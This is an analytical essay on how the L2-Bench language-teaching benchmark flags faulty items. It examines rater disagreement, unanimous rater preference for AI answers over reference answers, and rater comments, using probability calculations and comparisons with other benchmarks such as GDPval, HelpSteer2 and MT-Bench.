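To help find out why the raters disagreed, the team could subtract each rater's average from their ratings and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. A clear rise would show that the raters agreed about which rubrics were better and differed only in how harshly they scored. If alpha stayed near zero, they disagreed about the rubrics themselves.

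### The case of "Giving Feedback"

The "Giving Feedback" competency shows how hard disagreement is to interpret, even with all these statistics. The pilot's raters found its tasks realistic, but their mean rating for the adequacy of its rubrics was the second-lowest of any competency. These adequacy ratings also varied more than those for any other competency (standard deviation 1.13). Cronbach's alpha was 0.76, the second-highest for a single competency, while Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01.

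Edgell and colleagues present this as a calibration problem. They think the rubrics are coherent and the students applied different standards to them. There is a good argument for this, because competent teachers differ about feedback. One rubric criterion awards 5 points for giving feedback only on the most important areas. A teacher who believes in correcting every mistake could fairly call this criterion a poor way to tell good answers from bad ones, while a teacher who worries about discouraging learners could call it essential.

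But there may also have been a gap in the rubric. The pilot paper lists four consensus criteria for feedback, on the causes of errors, priorities, explanations and follow-up activities. None of them is about mentioning what the learner did well. The version in the later paper has six criteria, including one worth 6 points for feedback on at least one positive aspect of the learner's performance. The team does not link this addition to the ratings. Still, if some of the students noticed the omission and others did not, the mean would have been lower and the spread wider, as in the pilot.

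A difference in teaching philosophy, a missing criterion and untrained raters would all produce much the same disagreement in the ratings. A difference in philosophy would be a reason to keep the items as they are, a missing criterion would be a reason to revise their shared criteria, and untrained raters would be a reason to find other raters. None would be a reason to delete the items. The disagreement trigger would probably have left most of them unflagged anyway, because 1.13 is far below its threshold of 2.0.

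### Error or real variation in judgement

Researchers who build datasets have argued about this for years, mostly over labels, which are the answers people assign to items, such as "toxic" for a social media post. The traditional view is that each item has one correct label, and that anyone who gives a different one either made a mistake or was given an unclear item.

There is a practical argument for treating such items as faulty in a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels. When the flagged items were inspected by hand, some had no stable best answer because they had duplicate options, depended on a convention, or asked for a choice between two almost equally good responses. Such items can be useful for training a model, where errors average out over many examples. But a benchmark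 treats each label as the truth when ranking models, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable choice. These items were also the hardest to classify as errors, and they were concentrated further down the list of suspects, where the method's precision fell.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Barbara Plank's position paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), which argues that the conventional approach wrongly assumes that each item has a single true label. People may label an item differently because the matter is subjective or because several answers are plausible, and a dataset that keeps only the majority's answer loses this variation. Plank wants researchers to account for it in data, models and evaluation, and lists datasets that preserve every individual label.

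Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new judgements on each of a set of picture-and-sentence pairs that already had one label each from the original dataset. Judges decided whether the picture supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. The new majority confirmed 83% of the "contradicts" labels, 71% of the "open" labels and 69% of the "supports" labels. A benchmark with one label per item would thus have marked as wrong many answers that most of the new judges preferred, as the traditional view would predict for unclear items.

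The changes followed a pattern, however. Of the labels that had been "supports", 23% became "open", and direct switches between "supports" and "contradicts" were rare. People mostly differed over how much evidence is enough. On L2-Bench's scale, such differences would look like a mixture of 3s and 4s. An advantage of the disagreement trigger's very high cut-off is that these differences don't set it off.

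*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches different answers under two assumptions. The first is that every item has one correct label and any departure from it is an error. Under this assumption, ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to be mislabelled. Part of this association is built in, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of labels itself, so it supports the traditional view less strongly than it appears to. The second assumption is that each person has their own correct label for an item. Under this assumption, most of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual people, and little from the difficulty of the items. The researchers concluded that collecting more data would not make the disagreement disappear.

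The same researchers had four people judge one another's labels on 500 items. The standard deviation between judges (1.08 on the model's scale) was slightly larger than between items (0.97), so a dataset builder who looks only at items would miss about half of this variation.

People may also disagree because they understand the rating question differently. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches benchmarks for items relevant to a given use. When two annotators disagreed about relevance, both often had sensible reasons. For instance, they differed on whether classifying the sentiment of a text is relevant to "detecting emotional support in conversations". L2-Bench's question about an "authentic L2 educational scenario" can also be read in different ways. One teacher may ask whether such a situation could arise anywhere, and another whether it would arise at their own school.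 If they give a 5 and a 1 for this reason, the problem is the wording of the question, and the item may be fine.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreements about what a task involves from disagreements about how well a benchmark measures it. In its survey of 46 practitioners in language technology, people who worked on the same established tasks disagreed about how well defined those tasks were. For sentiment analysis, ratings of clarity ranged from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. Some disagreements about what a task involves may never end, because they concern what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Everyone recognises that justice, for example, is important, but people keep disagreeing about what it looks like.

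Good teaching is probably such a concept. If a rater rejects a rubric because it rewards a teaching method they do not believe in, rewording it will not resolve the disagreement. If the rater accepts the method but thinks the weights are wrong, the team can correct them. An expert reviewing a polarising item would therefore need to find out whether raters disagree about the method or the weights before deciding what to do.

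The L2-Bench team has moved towards the second view. The exclusion protocol links high disagreement with confusion, although reviewers must also consider whether the disagreement is normal for a subjective field. In the later paper, Edgell and colleagues treat disagreement as an "informative signal about construct complexity" and suggest that there may be no single correct way to teach. They also conclude that results for whole competencies are more informative than conclusions about single items, because individual ratings are noisy. This conclusion is sensible given their data, but it is somewhat at odds with a protocol that flags single items on the basis of three to five ratings.

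### What a benchmark loses without contested items

Removing every contested item would make a benchmark's scores easier to defend, but it could also make the benchmark a worse guide to how models perform in practice. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz and Agustoslu (2026) tested two families of models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, on classifying social media content. They kept the individual human labels and analysed the items people agreed on separately from those they disagreed on. The larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized models where disagreement was high.

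Someone who saw only the results for the first group would probably choose the largest model, which could be the wrong choice for contested posts. Ruiz and Agustoslu conclude that benchmarks based only on consensus can overstate what models can do in such fields. Their evidence comes from two model families and one dataset, so the pattern may not hold for language teaching. But there is some reason to expect a similar effect in L2-Bench, where models did less well on open-ended competencies, including giving feedback, than on structured ones such as lesson planning. The pilot's adequacy ratings also varied most for giving feedback. Deleting the items that divided the raters might well remove some of the items that are hardest for models.

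Ruiz and Agustoslu report the two groups separately, which avoids the choice between keeping and deleting contested items. L2-Bench could label its contested items and publish one score with them and another without. This works only if the contested items are sound. Raters can also disagree about an item because its attachment is missing, and keeping that item would preserve a mistake.

### Two other rules for disagreement

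Two benchmarks from 2026 have rules similar to L2-Bench's trigger. Both rules concern disagreement about models' answers, and neither causes a test item to be deleted.

Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing*, gave 240 Arabic tasks to twelve models and had three AI judges score every answer from 0 to 5. They flagged an answer for review if its highest and lowest scores were at least 3 points apart, but left its score unchanged. They flagged 561 of the 2,880 answers, about one in five.

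People then reviewed the flagged answers and found that much of the disagreement came from the judges. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the harshest in 81% of the flagged cases, with an average score of 2.6 compared with 3.8 and 3.7 for the others. Some judges also marked correct answers as wrong or gave scores that contradicted their own explanations. In other cases the answers were at fault. For example, 63 contained reasoning in Chinese or Japanese although the task required Arabic, and not all the judges penalised this. Only a smaller group of disagreements were matters of taste.

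Disagreement was most common in logical reasoning, at 38.2% of answers, and least common in answering questions from a given text, at 7.3%. Logic tasks often have a definite answer, but a judge has to work out that answer correctly before it can recognise it. High disagreement is therefore not a reliable sign that a task is subjective.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied whether models offer comfort in place of practical help. They scored 4,134 answers on scales from 0 to 3. Whenever their scores differed by 2 or more points, they discussed the answer and tried to reach a consensus. For the published results they averaged their two scores, and they checked that using the higher or lower score instead would not change the ranking of the models.

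| | What is judged | Who judges | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgell and colleagues | Test items | Five people (planned) | Standard deviation above 2.0 on a 1-to-5 scale | Expert review, possible exclusion |
| Alsubhi and colleagues | Models' answers | Three AI models | Range of 3 or more on a 0-to-5 scale | Human review, same score |
| Ariel and Laban | Models' answers | Two people | Gap of 2 or more on a 0-to-3 scale | Discussion between the raters |

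Discussion is a good way to find slips and misread instructions, and it suits two colleagues who know the scoring guide well. It would be hard to organise for L2-Bench's practitioners, who were spread around the world. It could also hide real differences if the less confident person gives way, which is a greater risk when the question is what counts as good teaching.

The range used by Alsubhi and colleagues is easier to understand than a standard deviation and leaves no doubt about the formula. But a single unusual rating can produce a wide range, and the chance of getting one grows with the number of raters. With five raters, a rule based on a range of 3 would flag about a third of the typical items described above, or more than 400 of L2-Bench's planned 1,300, while the standard deviation rule would flag about two items.

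A rule between these extremes would flag an item when its raters split into two camps, with at least two of the five giving a 1 or a 2 and at least two giving a 4 or a 5. It would flag an item rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but not one with a single dissenter. About 6% of typical items, or 77 out of 1,300, would be flagged.

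## What does it show when every rater prefers the AI's answer?

L2-Bench's protocol flags an item when all of its raters choose the AI system's answer over the reference in a blind comparison, because Edgell and colleagues see this as a "potential reference answer quality issue".

The comparison should favour the reference answer. Experts have edited and approved it, while the AI's answer is a single attempt at the model's default settings. The raters have also just read the rubric that the reference is meant to satisfy. If all five raters still prefer the AI's answer, the reference may well be weak.

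The strength of this evidence depends on how often raters pick an AI system's answer when the reference is sound. The team wrote its rule expecting raters to prefer the reference about 70% of the time. In March 2026, practitioners preferred the reference 51.3% of the time, and at that rate the rule would flag many items by chance.

### Two meanings of "AI answer"

The trigger refers to an "AI answer", in quotation marks, but the same plan also uses that phrase for an answer that may be the reference. After comparing the two answers, some raters mark one of them against the rubric. The software picks that answer at random and presents it as the "AI answer". The team wanted to measure, among other things, whether practitioners are biased against answers they believe an AI wrote.

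The trigger could therefore mean the answer that the AI system wrote or the answer that later carries the label. Only the first reading is plausible, because raters choose before they see the label. If the software assigns the label by a fresh coin toss for each rater, the chance that a rater has picked the labelled answer is exactly 50%, regardless of the answers' quality. With five raters, the rule would then flag about 41 of the 1,300 planned items at random, and the flags would provide no evidence about the references.

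### Unanimity by chance

If each rater independently picks the AI system's answer with probability *p*, all *n* raters pick it with probability *p*^*n*. Multiplying this probability by 1,300 gives the number of items the trigger would flag if every item had the same *p*.

| Chance that a rater picks the AI's answer | Items flagged, five raters | Items flagged, three raters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 35 |
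| 50% | 41 | 163 |
| 80% | 426 | 666 |

The first row matches what the team expected. Three flags in 1,300 items would be easy to review, and a unanimous panel would be unusual enough to deserve attention. At 50%, there would be almost as many flags as the 50 exclusions the team allows. At 80%, experts would have to review a third of the dataset.

Unanimity is even more likely to occur by chance when very few people rate an item. In the practitioner study, about 190 of the 474 rated items had fewer than three ratings. Even if all of these had two ratings, the raters would unanimously prefer the AI's answer on about 45 of them by chance. A rule based on unanimity needs a minimum number of raters, which the protocol does not set.

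As models improve, unanimous preference for the AI's answer becomes a weaker sign of a poor reference. Suppose 65 of the 1,300 items (5%) have a poor reference, and a rater who sees a poor reference picks the AI's answer 90% of the time. Five raters would then all pick the AI's answer on 59% of these items, producing 38 flags. The number of false alarms depends on how often raters prefer the AI's answer to the other 1,235 references.

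| Chance that a rater picks the AI's answer over a sound reference | Sound references flagged | Poor references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 38 | 93% |
| 50% | 39 | 38 | 50% |
| 80% | 405 | 38 | 9% |

The 5% and 90% are invented, but other plausible values give the same pattern. In the first row a poor reference is 243 times as likely to cause a flag as a sound one, and in the last row only 1.8 times, although the items are the same in every row. The team would need 27 raters per item to make unanimity as rare at 80% as it is with five raters at 30%.

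The 405 flags in the last row are arguably not false alarms, because a reference answer is meant to be a model answer, and it no longer is one if most teachers prefer the AI's version. But this is a reason to rewrite the references as a group, and a trigger meant to find the few bad ones would be of little help with that.

### What the practitioners chose

In the March 2026 study, Edgell and colleagues collected 1,402 comparisons between reference answers and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Practitioners picked the AI's answer 48.7% of the time and the reference 51.3% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference and clearly incompatible with a 70% preference for the reference. At a rate of 48.7%, all raters would prefer the AI's answer by chance on about 36 of 1,300 items with five raters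 per item, and on about 150 with three.

The reference's share ranged from 44.6%, for planning activities, to 56.8% in eleven of the twelve competencies. In the twelfth, handling learners' emotions, practitioners picked the reference in 64 of 100 comparisons. The team takes this as evidence that practitioners notice quality differences in tasks that require sensitivity to people. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004, while an exact two-tailed test on 64 out of 100 gives 0.007. With twelve competencies tested, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

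For the other eleven competencies, the team suggests that practitioners cannot tell a leading model's answers from expert-reviewed ones. An even split could also mean that practitioners clearly preferred the AI's answer on half the items and the reference on the other half. The number of unanimous items would help to separate these explanations. Three raters who guess at random all choose the same answer on a quarter of the items, while three with clear and shared preferences do so on nearly all of them. Edgell and colleagues report only the averages. They also note that the study had no "no preference" option, so a practitioner who saw no difference had to guess, and some of the votes for the AI's answer must have been guesses.

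The result is also weaker evidence about human experts than it may seem, because the references began as drafts by Claude models. For the pilot dataset, the newest of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Practitioners were therefore probably comparing an expert-edited answer from an older model with an unedited answer from a newer one. The even split could mean that one or two generations of model progress improved the answers about as much as the experts' editing did.

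Marking against the rubric gives a separate measure of quality. Practitioners passed the references on only 80.9% of criteria. The software had labelled the references as AI answers before this marking, so prejudice against AI could explain part of the shortfall. The AI's own answers carried the same label, so the two pass rates can be compared fairly. If practitioners also passed the AI's answers on 81% of criteria, the references would have no advantage even on the rubric they were supposed to satisfy.

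An AI judge graded the reference answers more leniently than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the expected verdict on 89.9% of the criteria across 48 tasks, without seeing a second copy of the reference as a guide. On the remaining criteria, about one in ten, it either found fault with the reference answer or misread the criterion.

### AI answers that match or correct the experts'

Other fields have produced similar results, some of them with references that people wrote themselves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks based on the professionals' real work. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled documents, spreadsheets and other products, spending over an hour on an average comparison, whereas L2-Bench allows about five minutes. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

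That was in October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. More recent results from the same tasks often leave out the human work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, uses an adapted version that reports Elo ratings, a system from chess. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. This ranks the models but doesn't show how often either would beat a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw such a change and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models, so that the benchmark can always measure further improvement.

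GDPval also shows how uncertain a single comparison is. Two experts who judged the same product agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. The L2-Bench team was therefore right to require more than one vote before doubting a reference.

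In physics, an AI's disagreement with reference solutions has exposed errors in those solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, with their solutions. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of them. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all the disputed answers turned out to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

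This worked because the specialists could settle disagreements by redoing the calculation. A teacher who rereads two explanations of speaking anxiety, by contrast, may prefer the same one again. It also worked because the model was very strong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another model in the study, got 23 of the 50 problems wrong even after the corrections, so most of its disagreements with the specialists were its own mistakes.

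There is a case for comparing a subjective benchmark's references with answers from a weaker model. If teachers all prefer a mediocre model's answer, the reference is almost certainly poor, but they may all prefer the best available model's answer even when the reference is good. To keep its trigger meaningful, L2-Bench could use a model that raters choose over the references about 30% of the time, and keep that model when newer ones come out. It would then miss references that are merely out of date, which is acceptable if the aim is to catch faulty ones.

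### Length, style and shared preferences

Raters can agree on the AI's answer for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the reference, such as length. Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and the AI's answer is longer on half the items. They would pick the AI's answer 50% of the time, much as the practitioners did. But five raters would be unanimous for the AI on about 111 of 1,300 items, instead of the 41 expected if each choice were a coin flip, and the AI's answer would be the longer one on 109 of those 111.

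Reviewers could check for this by comparing the two answers' word counts on flagged and unflagged items. But they should be careful about dismissing a flag because of length. In the speaking-anxiety example, an answer that also covers self-efficacy and self-regulated learning is longer than one that omits them, and it deserves its extra points.

Presentation also affects which answer raters prefer. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, layout and unnecessary length, its win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from tidier formatting. In L2-Bench, if each rater's chance of preferring the AI's answer rose from 50% to 55%, the number of items flagged by chance with five raters would rise from 41 to 65.

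Style can also reveal who wrote an answer. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. L2-Bench's raters probably had fewer clues, since both answers came at least partly from Claude models. A bias against AI could not explain a flag, because it would push raters towards the reference. A unanimous preference for the AI's answer is stronger evidence against the reference if the raters recognise that answer and dislike AI.

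It is harder to rule out that the raters agreed because they share an idea of good teaching. More than half of the practitioners (55%) were based in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. If most teachers in these countries favour the same method, and the AI's answer happens to use it, five votes represent fewer than five independent opinions. All five raters could then prefer the AI's answer to a reference that suits classrooms elsewhere. Adding similar raters would not help, but adding one or two from the setting described in the task might.

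AI judges would be much cheaper than the raters here, but a poor substitute for them. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks, an AI judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%, with a margin of error wide enough to include both 55% and 84%). Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with people when it assessed capable OpenAI models, and they link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Five judges with the same preference would often be unanimous, so their unanimity would mean little.

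### Replacing the reference and keeping the item

Even when the reference is poor, the task and rubric may be sound. Practitioners rated both highly, and the raters' unanimous preference for the AI's answer isn't evidence against either. Deleting the item would waste the task and rubric, and writing a new reference would take the team much less work than writing a new item. Chandra and colleagues similarly corrected the faulty solutions to physics problems and kept the problems. For two other problems whose wording left a convention open, they changed the grading key to accept each convention that models had used.

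Before replacing a reference, reviewers need to check that it is at fault by marking both answers against the rubric. If the AI's answer scores higher, the reference needs replacing. If the reference scores higher even though every rater prefers the AI's answer, the rubric probably leaves out something that teachers value, and a new reference would not fix that. The practitioner study provides only part of the data needed for this check, because each rater who did any marking marked only one of the two answers.

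Replacing the reference with the winning AI answer would be convenient, since five practitioners have already endorsed it, but in L2-Bench this could bias the marking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the AI answers and also marks every system's work, so it would be marking other systems with its own writing as the guide, and any tendency to favour Claude's style could grow. Using an answer from another company's model would avoid this, as would having an expert thoroughly edit the AI answer.

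The team could also leave the reference out and mark a flagged item from its rubric alone. The worked HealthBench examples in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) do this, giving a question, an answer and the rubric's criteria but no reference answer. Edgell and colleagues' marking model matched the practitioners' majority verdict on 90.2% of criteria with references and 88.1% without. In a separate test on five tasks, it gave the same verdict three times in a row on every criterion with the reference and on 96.1% without it.

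So a good reference helps the marking a little. The tests did not include a bad reference, which could easily be worse than none because the marking model's instructions present the reference as an example of high quality. Until someone writes a better reference for a flagged item, marking it from the rubric alone is probably safer.

### When everyone prefers the reference

The protocol does not flag the opposite result, in which every rater prefers the reference. If raters preferred the reference 70% of the time, as the team expected, five of them would all prefer it on about 218 of 1,300 items. Flagging these would give reviewers too many items that had turned out as planned. These may even be the most useful items in the dataset, because an AI system still has something to learn from the experts on them.

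At the observed rate of 51.3%, chance would produce only about 46 such items, and some of them might be worth reviewing. An AI system can lose because the task is ambiguous. Suppose a teacher asks for "a short speaking test" and the model writes one for a single student, but the rubric's author meant one for a whole class. Raters who have just read the rubric know what the author meant and will pick the reference, even though the model's reading was just as reasonable. The vote would then make a faulty task look like a good one, and the reviewers would learn of the problem only if a rater mentioned it in a comment.

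## What do raters' written comments add to their scores?

A rating can show developers that someone dislikes an item. In a comment, the rater can also identify the kind of fault and where it occurs, and suggest a fix.

In the speaking-anxiety item, the learner asks only why the panic happens, yet 7 of the rubric's 40 points go to answers that provide strategies for managing it. A rater who finds this unfair might give the rubric a 3 for adequacy, which looks like indifference. A comment such as "the learner asks why, not what to do" would show that the rubric doesn't match the task and which criterion is responsible. Reviewers could then drop the criterion or add "What can I do about it?" to the question. Another teacher might reply that any good answer to an anxious learner offers help unasked, but the reviewers would know what the disagreement was about.

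L2-Bench's fifth trigger, which needs substantive comments from at least two raters, is meant for problems that ratings can easily miss, such as cultural bias, an ambiguous scenario or a mismatch between task and rubric. Most raters may not notice a cultural bias. Each rater may settle on one reading of an ambiguous scenario and find the task realistic. A mismatch may lower one rater's authenticity rating and another's adequacy rating, so neither mean falls far. The trigger can therefore flag an item that every rater scored 4 or 5.

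### The pilot teams' reports

Students in the 2025 pilot could attach notes to single items, and each team also wrote a report on problems across the benchmark. The teams thought that several sub-competencies (the narrower skills within each competency) were too simple and that some abilities mattered in several competencies. They also found some criteria more abstract or context-dependent than others.

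In response, Edgell and colleagues planned to vary the weights of consensus criteria by context, cover more cultural and geographic sensitivities in the universal criteria, and standardise the wording of equivalent tasks. By July 2026 the universal criteria had grown from five to nine, with separate penalties for ignoring a teacher's inexperience or a shortage of resources. Each consensus criterion still had a single fixed weight.

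The comment trigger would probably have missed most of these problems, because it counts comments on one item at a time. Suppose 20 raters each complain once, on a random item, about a criterion shared by all 108 planned items in a competency. On average, only one or two items would receive the two comments needed for a flag. Developers could avoid this by also counting complaints about each criterion across the whole dataset.

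### One comment or two

Requiring two comments protects the experts from stray objections. Suppose each of five raters raises a spurious objection to a sound item 5% of the time. The chance that at least two of them do so is

1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 = 2.3%

or about 29 items if all 1,300 are sound. A rule that needed only one comment would flag 294. The second comment also makes real faults harder to catch. If each rater notices and reports a real fault 30% of the time, the two-comment rule catches 47% of faults with five raters and 22% with three.

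| Raters | Sound items flagged, one comment | Sound items flagged, two comments | Faults caught, one comment | Faults caught, two comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 127 | 3 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 185 | 9 | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 294 | 29 | 83% | 47% |

For the 40% of items in the practitioner study with fewer than three ratings, the two-comment rule does almost nothing.

The choice between the two rules depends on how much time the experts have. If 65 of the 1,300 items are faulty and each has five raters, the stricter two-comment rule produces about 31 correct flags and 28 false ones, while the one-comment rule produces 54 correct flags and 279 false ones. The stricter rule misses 23 more faulty items but spares the experts 251 unnecessary reviews. At 20 minutes each, those reviews would take about 84 hours. That is a lot for a small development team, though it is only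 3.5% of the 2,400 hours that the team planned to ask of its raters.

All these figures assume that raters comment independently and that every item of the same kind is equally likely to draw a comment, but neither assumption is quite true. Some sound items look odd and attract more objections than others. If half of the sound items drew a spurious objection from 9% of raters and the other half from 1%, the average would still be 5%, but with five raters the two-comment rule would flag about 44 sound items instead of 29.

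Some faults are also easier to see than others. Suppose 55% of raters report an obvious fault and 5% report a subtle one. With five raters, at least two would report the fault in 87% of the items with obvious faults and in 2% of those with subtle ones. If the two kinds were equally common, this would catch 45% of the faults overall, close to the figure in the table, but nearly all of the subtle faults would remain.

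Raters may also influence one another, so an objection raised by two members of the same pilot team would be only slightly stronger evidence than an objection raised by one.

### Noticing a fault and reporting it

The 30% in these calculations assumes that a rater both notices the fault and writes about it. Edgell and colleagues made comments optional in the practitioner study. Some raters write very little (DIVE's researchers treated fewer than two comments as a warning sign), so a blank comment box is weak evidence that an item is sound.

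Suppose 60% of raters notice a fault and half of those report it. If all who noticed it reported it, the two-comment rule would catch far more faults, 91% with five raters and 65% with three. Requiring a short reason for every rating of 1 or 2 could increase reporting, but some raters would probably give a 3 to avoid the extra work, which would weaken the triggers based on low means. Asking everyone "What, if anything, would you change?" avoids that incentive but takes more of everyone's time.

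### Which comments count

The protocol does not define "substantive". A practical definition could require the comment to identify a part of the item and explain what is wrong with it. For example, "a class of 30 beginners could not do this in ten minutes" would qualify, but "not realistic" would not.

Someone has to read every comment to apply such a definition. With five raters for each of 1,300 items, a 5% rate of spurious objections would produce about 325 of them, which one person could read in a day or two. An outside reader would be better, because if the reader belongs to the development team, as the expert reviewers do, the people who wrote the items also decide which criticisms count.

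It is also unclear whether two comments must describe the same fault. Requiring a match would remove many false alarms. If spurious objections fell evenly into four kinds, the number of sound items flagged with five raters would drop from 29 to about 8. Detection of real faults would fall less, because comments from raters who notice the same fault should mostly match.

Raters may describe the same fault in different words. With the ambiguous request for "a short speaking test", for example, one rater may call the task vague and another may call the rubric too narrow because it assumes a whole class. Sorting comments by topic alone would separate these two, so the reader needs the item as well as the comments.

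A language model could cheaply do the first sorting and search for complaints that recur across many items. People would still need to check a sample, especially of the comments the model dismissed. Claude models drafted L2-Bench's items, and a related model might dismiss a comment because it shares the assumption the rater objected to.

### The lone specialist

Sometimes only one rater knows enough to see the fault in an item. More than 90% of L2-Bench's tasks name a country, covering 121 countries in total, but the practitioners who rated them were based in only 45. The team matched practitioners to competencies by role and expertise, then assigned items at random, so a task set in one country usually went to people who worked in others.

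Four of the 221 practitioners were based in Indonesia. If five practitioners chosen at random rated a task set in Indonesia, the chance of including at least one of those four would be about 9%, and the chance of including two would be about 1 in 400. A second rater who works there will therefore almost never be available to support a local objection to the task.

The other triggers also miss one rater's objection when the other four on the panel approve of the item. If one teacher correctly pointed out that a task's holiday falls outside the local school year, no trigger would flag the item.

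One comment should be enough to send an item to review when reviewers can check the claim themselves, as they could check the one about the holiday against a school calendar. A second comment is more useful when the objection is a matter of judgement, for example that a rubric gives too much weight to grammar. Treating the two kinds of objection differently would catch more specialist objections without sending every complaint to the experts. It would also partly avoid a weakness of the one-comment rule, which is that practitioners could rate up to 30 items each, so one person who disliked everything could flag all 30.

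### Buttons and fixed questions

Buttons make problems easier to report and to count than free text does. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used them for *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of human ratings of AI answers for training other models. Annotators had to flag a task as invalid, and skip it, if it

- contained personal information
- required fluency in a language other than English
- required coding ability
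- asked about the AI assistant's own identity, licence or characteristics

The guidelines explain which tasks are valid. For example, "Can you speak French?" is valid because a model can answer it mostly in English.

None of these four reasons means that a task is badly written. Coding tasks were invalid because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. In L2-Bench's pilot, the students left 57% of the possible ratings blank, and the share was higher for two specialised competencies: evaluating a student's performance (69%) and supporting a teacher's professional development (63%). Edgell and colleagues suggest that only students who felt qualified may have answered. Others may have run out of time or found the task impossible to understand. Separate buttons for "I can't judge this" and "Something is wrong with this item" would have helped to tell these cases apart.

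Fixed options need careful wording too. HelpSteer2's annotators could also tick boxes about an answer's faults. One list in the guidelines describes a box as meaning that the answer "fails to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt", but a later list describes what seems to be the same box as "Instruction is based on a false premise". A tick could therefore mean a fault in either the answer or the task. Fixed options also cover only the faults that developers thought of in advance, which is a good reason to keep a text box beside them.

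A compulsory question about clarity can reveal problems that raters wouldn't mention in a comment. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), annotators judged AI-written text in two stages. They first decided whether they could understand a statement in its context, and only then whether the source supported it. L2-Bench could similarly ask "Is it clear what this person wants?" before the authenticity rating. The developers would then learn how many raters found each task unclear. However, raters who each confidently understood a task differently would still answer yes.

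### Whether writing reasons improves judgement

Having to give a reason might make raters think harder, but the evidence for this is thin. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) examined online workers who judged statements about COVID-19 and justified their verdicts with a web page and some text. It links accuracy to copying text from the page and also to writing in one's own words. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which covers several batches of workers, also links accuracy to copied text. Both describe the differences as small. Neither shows that asking for reasons makes anyone more accurate, because both compare kinds of justification among people who all had to provide one, and careful workers may simply write better justifications.

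L2-Bench reports a more direct comparison, but with AI judges. Some judges returned only a pass or fail for each criterion, while others had to write a critique first. When given the reference answer, the judges that wrote no critiques agreed with the practitioners' majority on 89–91% of criteria, depending on the model, while those that wrote critiques agreed on 83–85%. Judges were also less consistent when they wrote critiques, giving the same verdict three times in a row on about 84% of criteria, compared with 93% when they did not. These figures are averaged across four models, with and without references. (The paper puts this gap at about 5 points, but its published figures give 9.) The instructions that asked for critiques also contained worked examples, which may account for some of the difference, and people may not respond to a request for critiques as AI models do.

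The critiques were still useful for finding out why verdicts changed. The team used them to sort 101 unstable verdicts by cause, which the verdicts alone would not have allowed. In 41 cases the answer was close to the line between pass and fail, a difficulty that practitioners also mentioned in their comments. In another 21 the judge could interpret the criterion in more than one way, and in 10 it was unclear whether the answer had to state something explicitly. In 11 cases the judge confused positive and negative wording, a risk with criteria that an answer "meets" by being inappropriate. Rewording the criteria might prevent many of the last three kinds, but would do little for borderline answers.

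### Error reports after release

Users often examine an item more closely than any rater did, because they want to know why their model failed it. Wang and colleagues, for example, found wrong reference answers in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. For 30 questions on coding, mathematics and reasoning, an AI judge compares each answer with a reference that an earlier version of GPT-4 wrote, and 13 of those references were wrong. Wang and colleagues had a newer version write replacements, checked these by hand, and sent them to the benchmark's creators.

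With the new references and a newer judge, MT-Bench scores explained 82% of the variation in ten models' popularity with human users, up from 70%. The newer judge may account for some of the improvement. A report like this doesn't need a second complaint to support it, because anyone can check whether the answers are right.

L2-Bench's users can do the same kind of checking, since the team has published the tasks, rubrics and reference answers. One example in the July 2026 paper seems to contain an error. A teacher wants a 45-minute lesson for teenagers based on a text about AI in music. The paper labels the task's context as partly specified, so the criterion for suiting the context should be worth 5 points, but the paper gives it 10, the weight for fully specified tasks. An answer that missed only this criterion would score 85% instead of 92%. Practitioners were unlikely to notice the error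 because the items they received did not include the context label.

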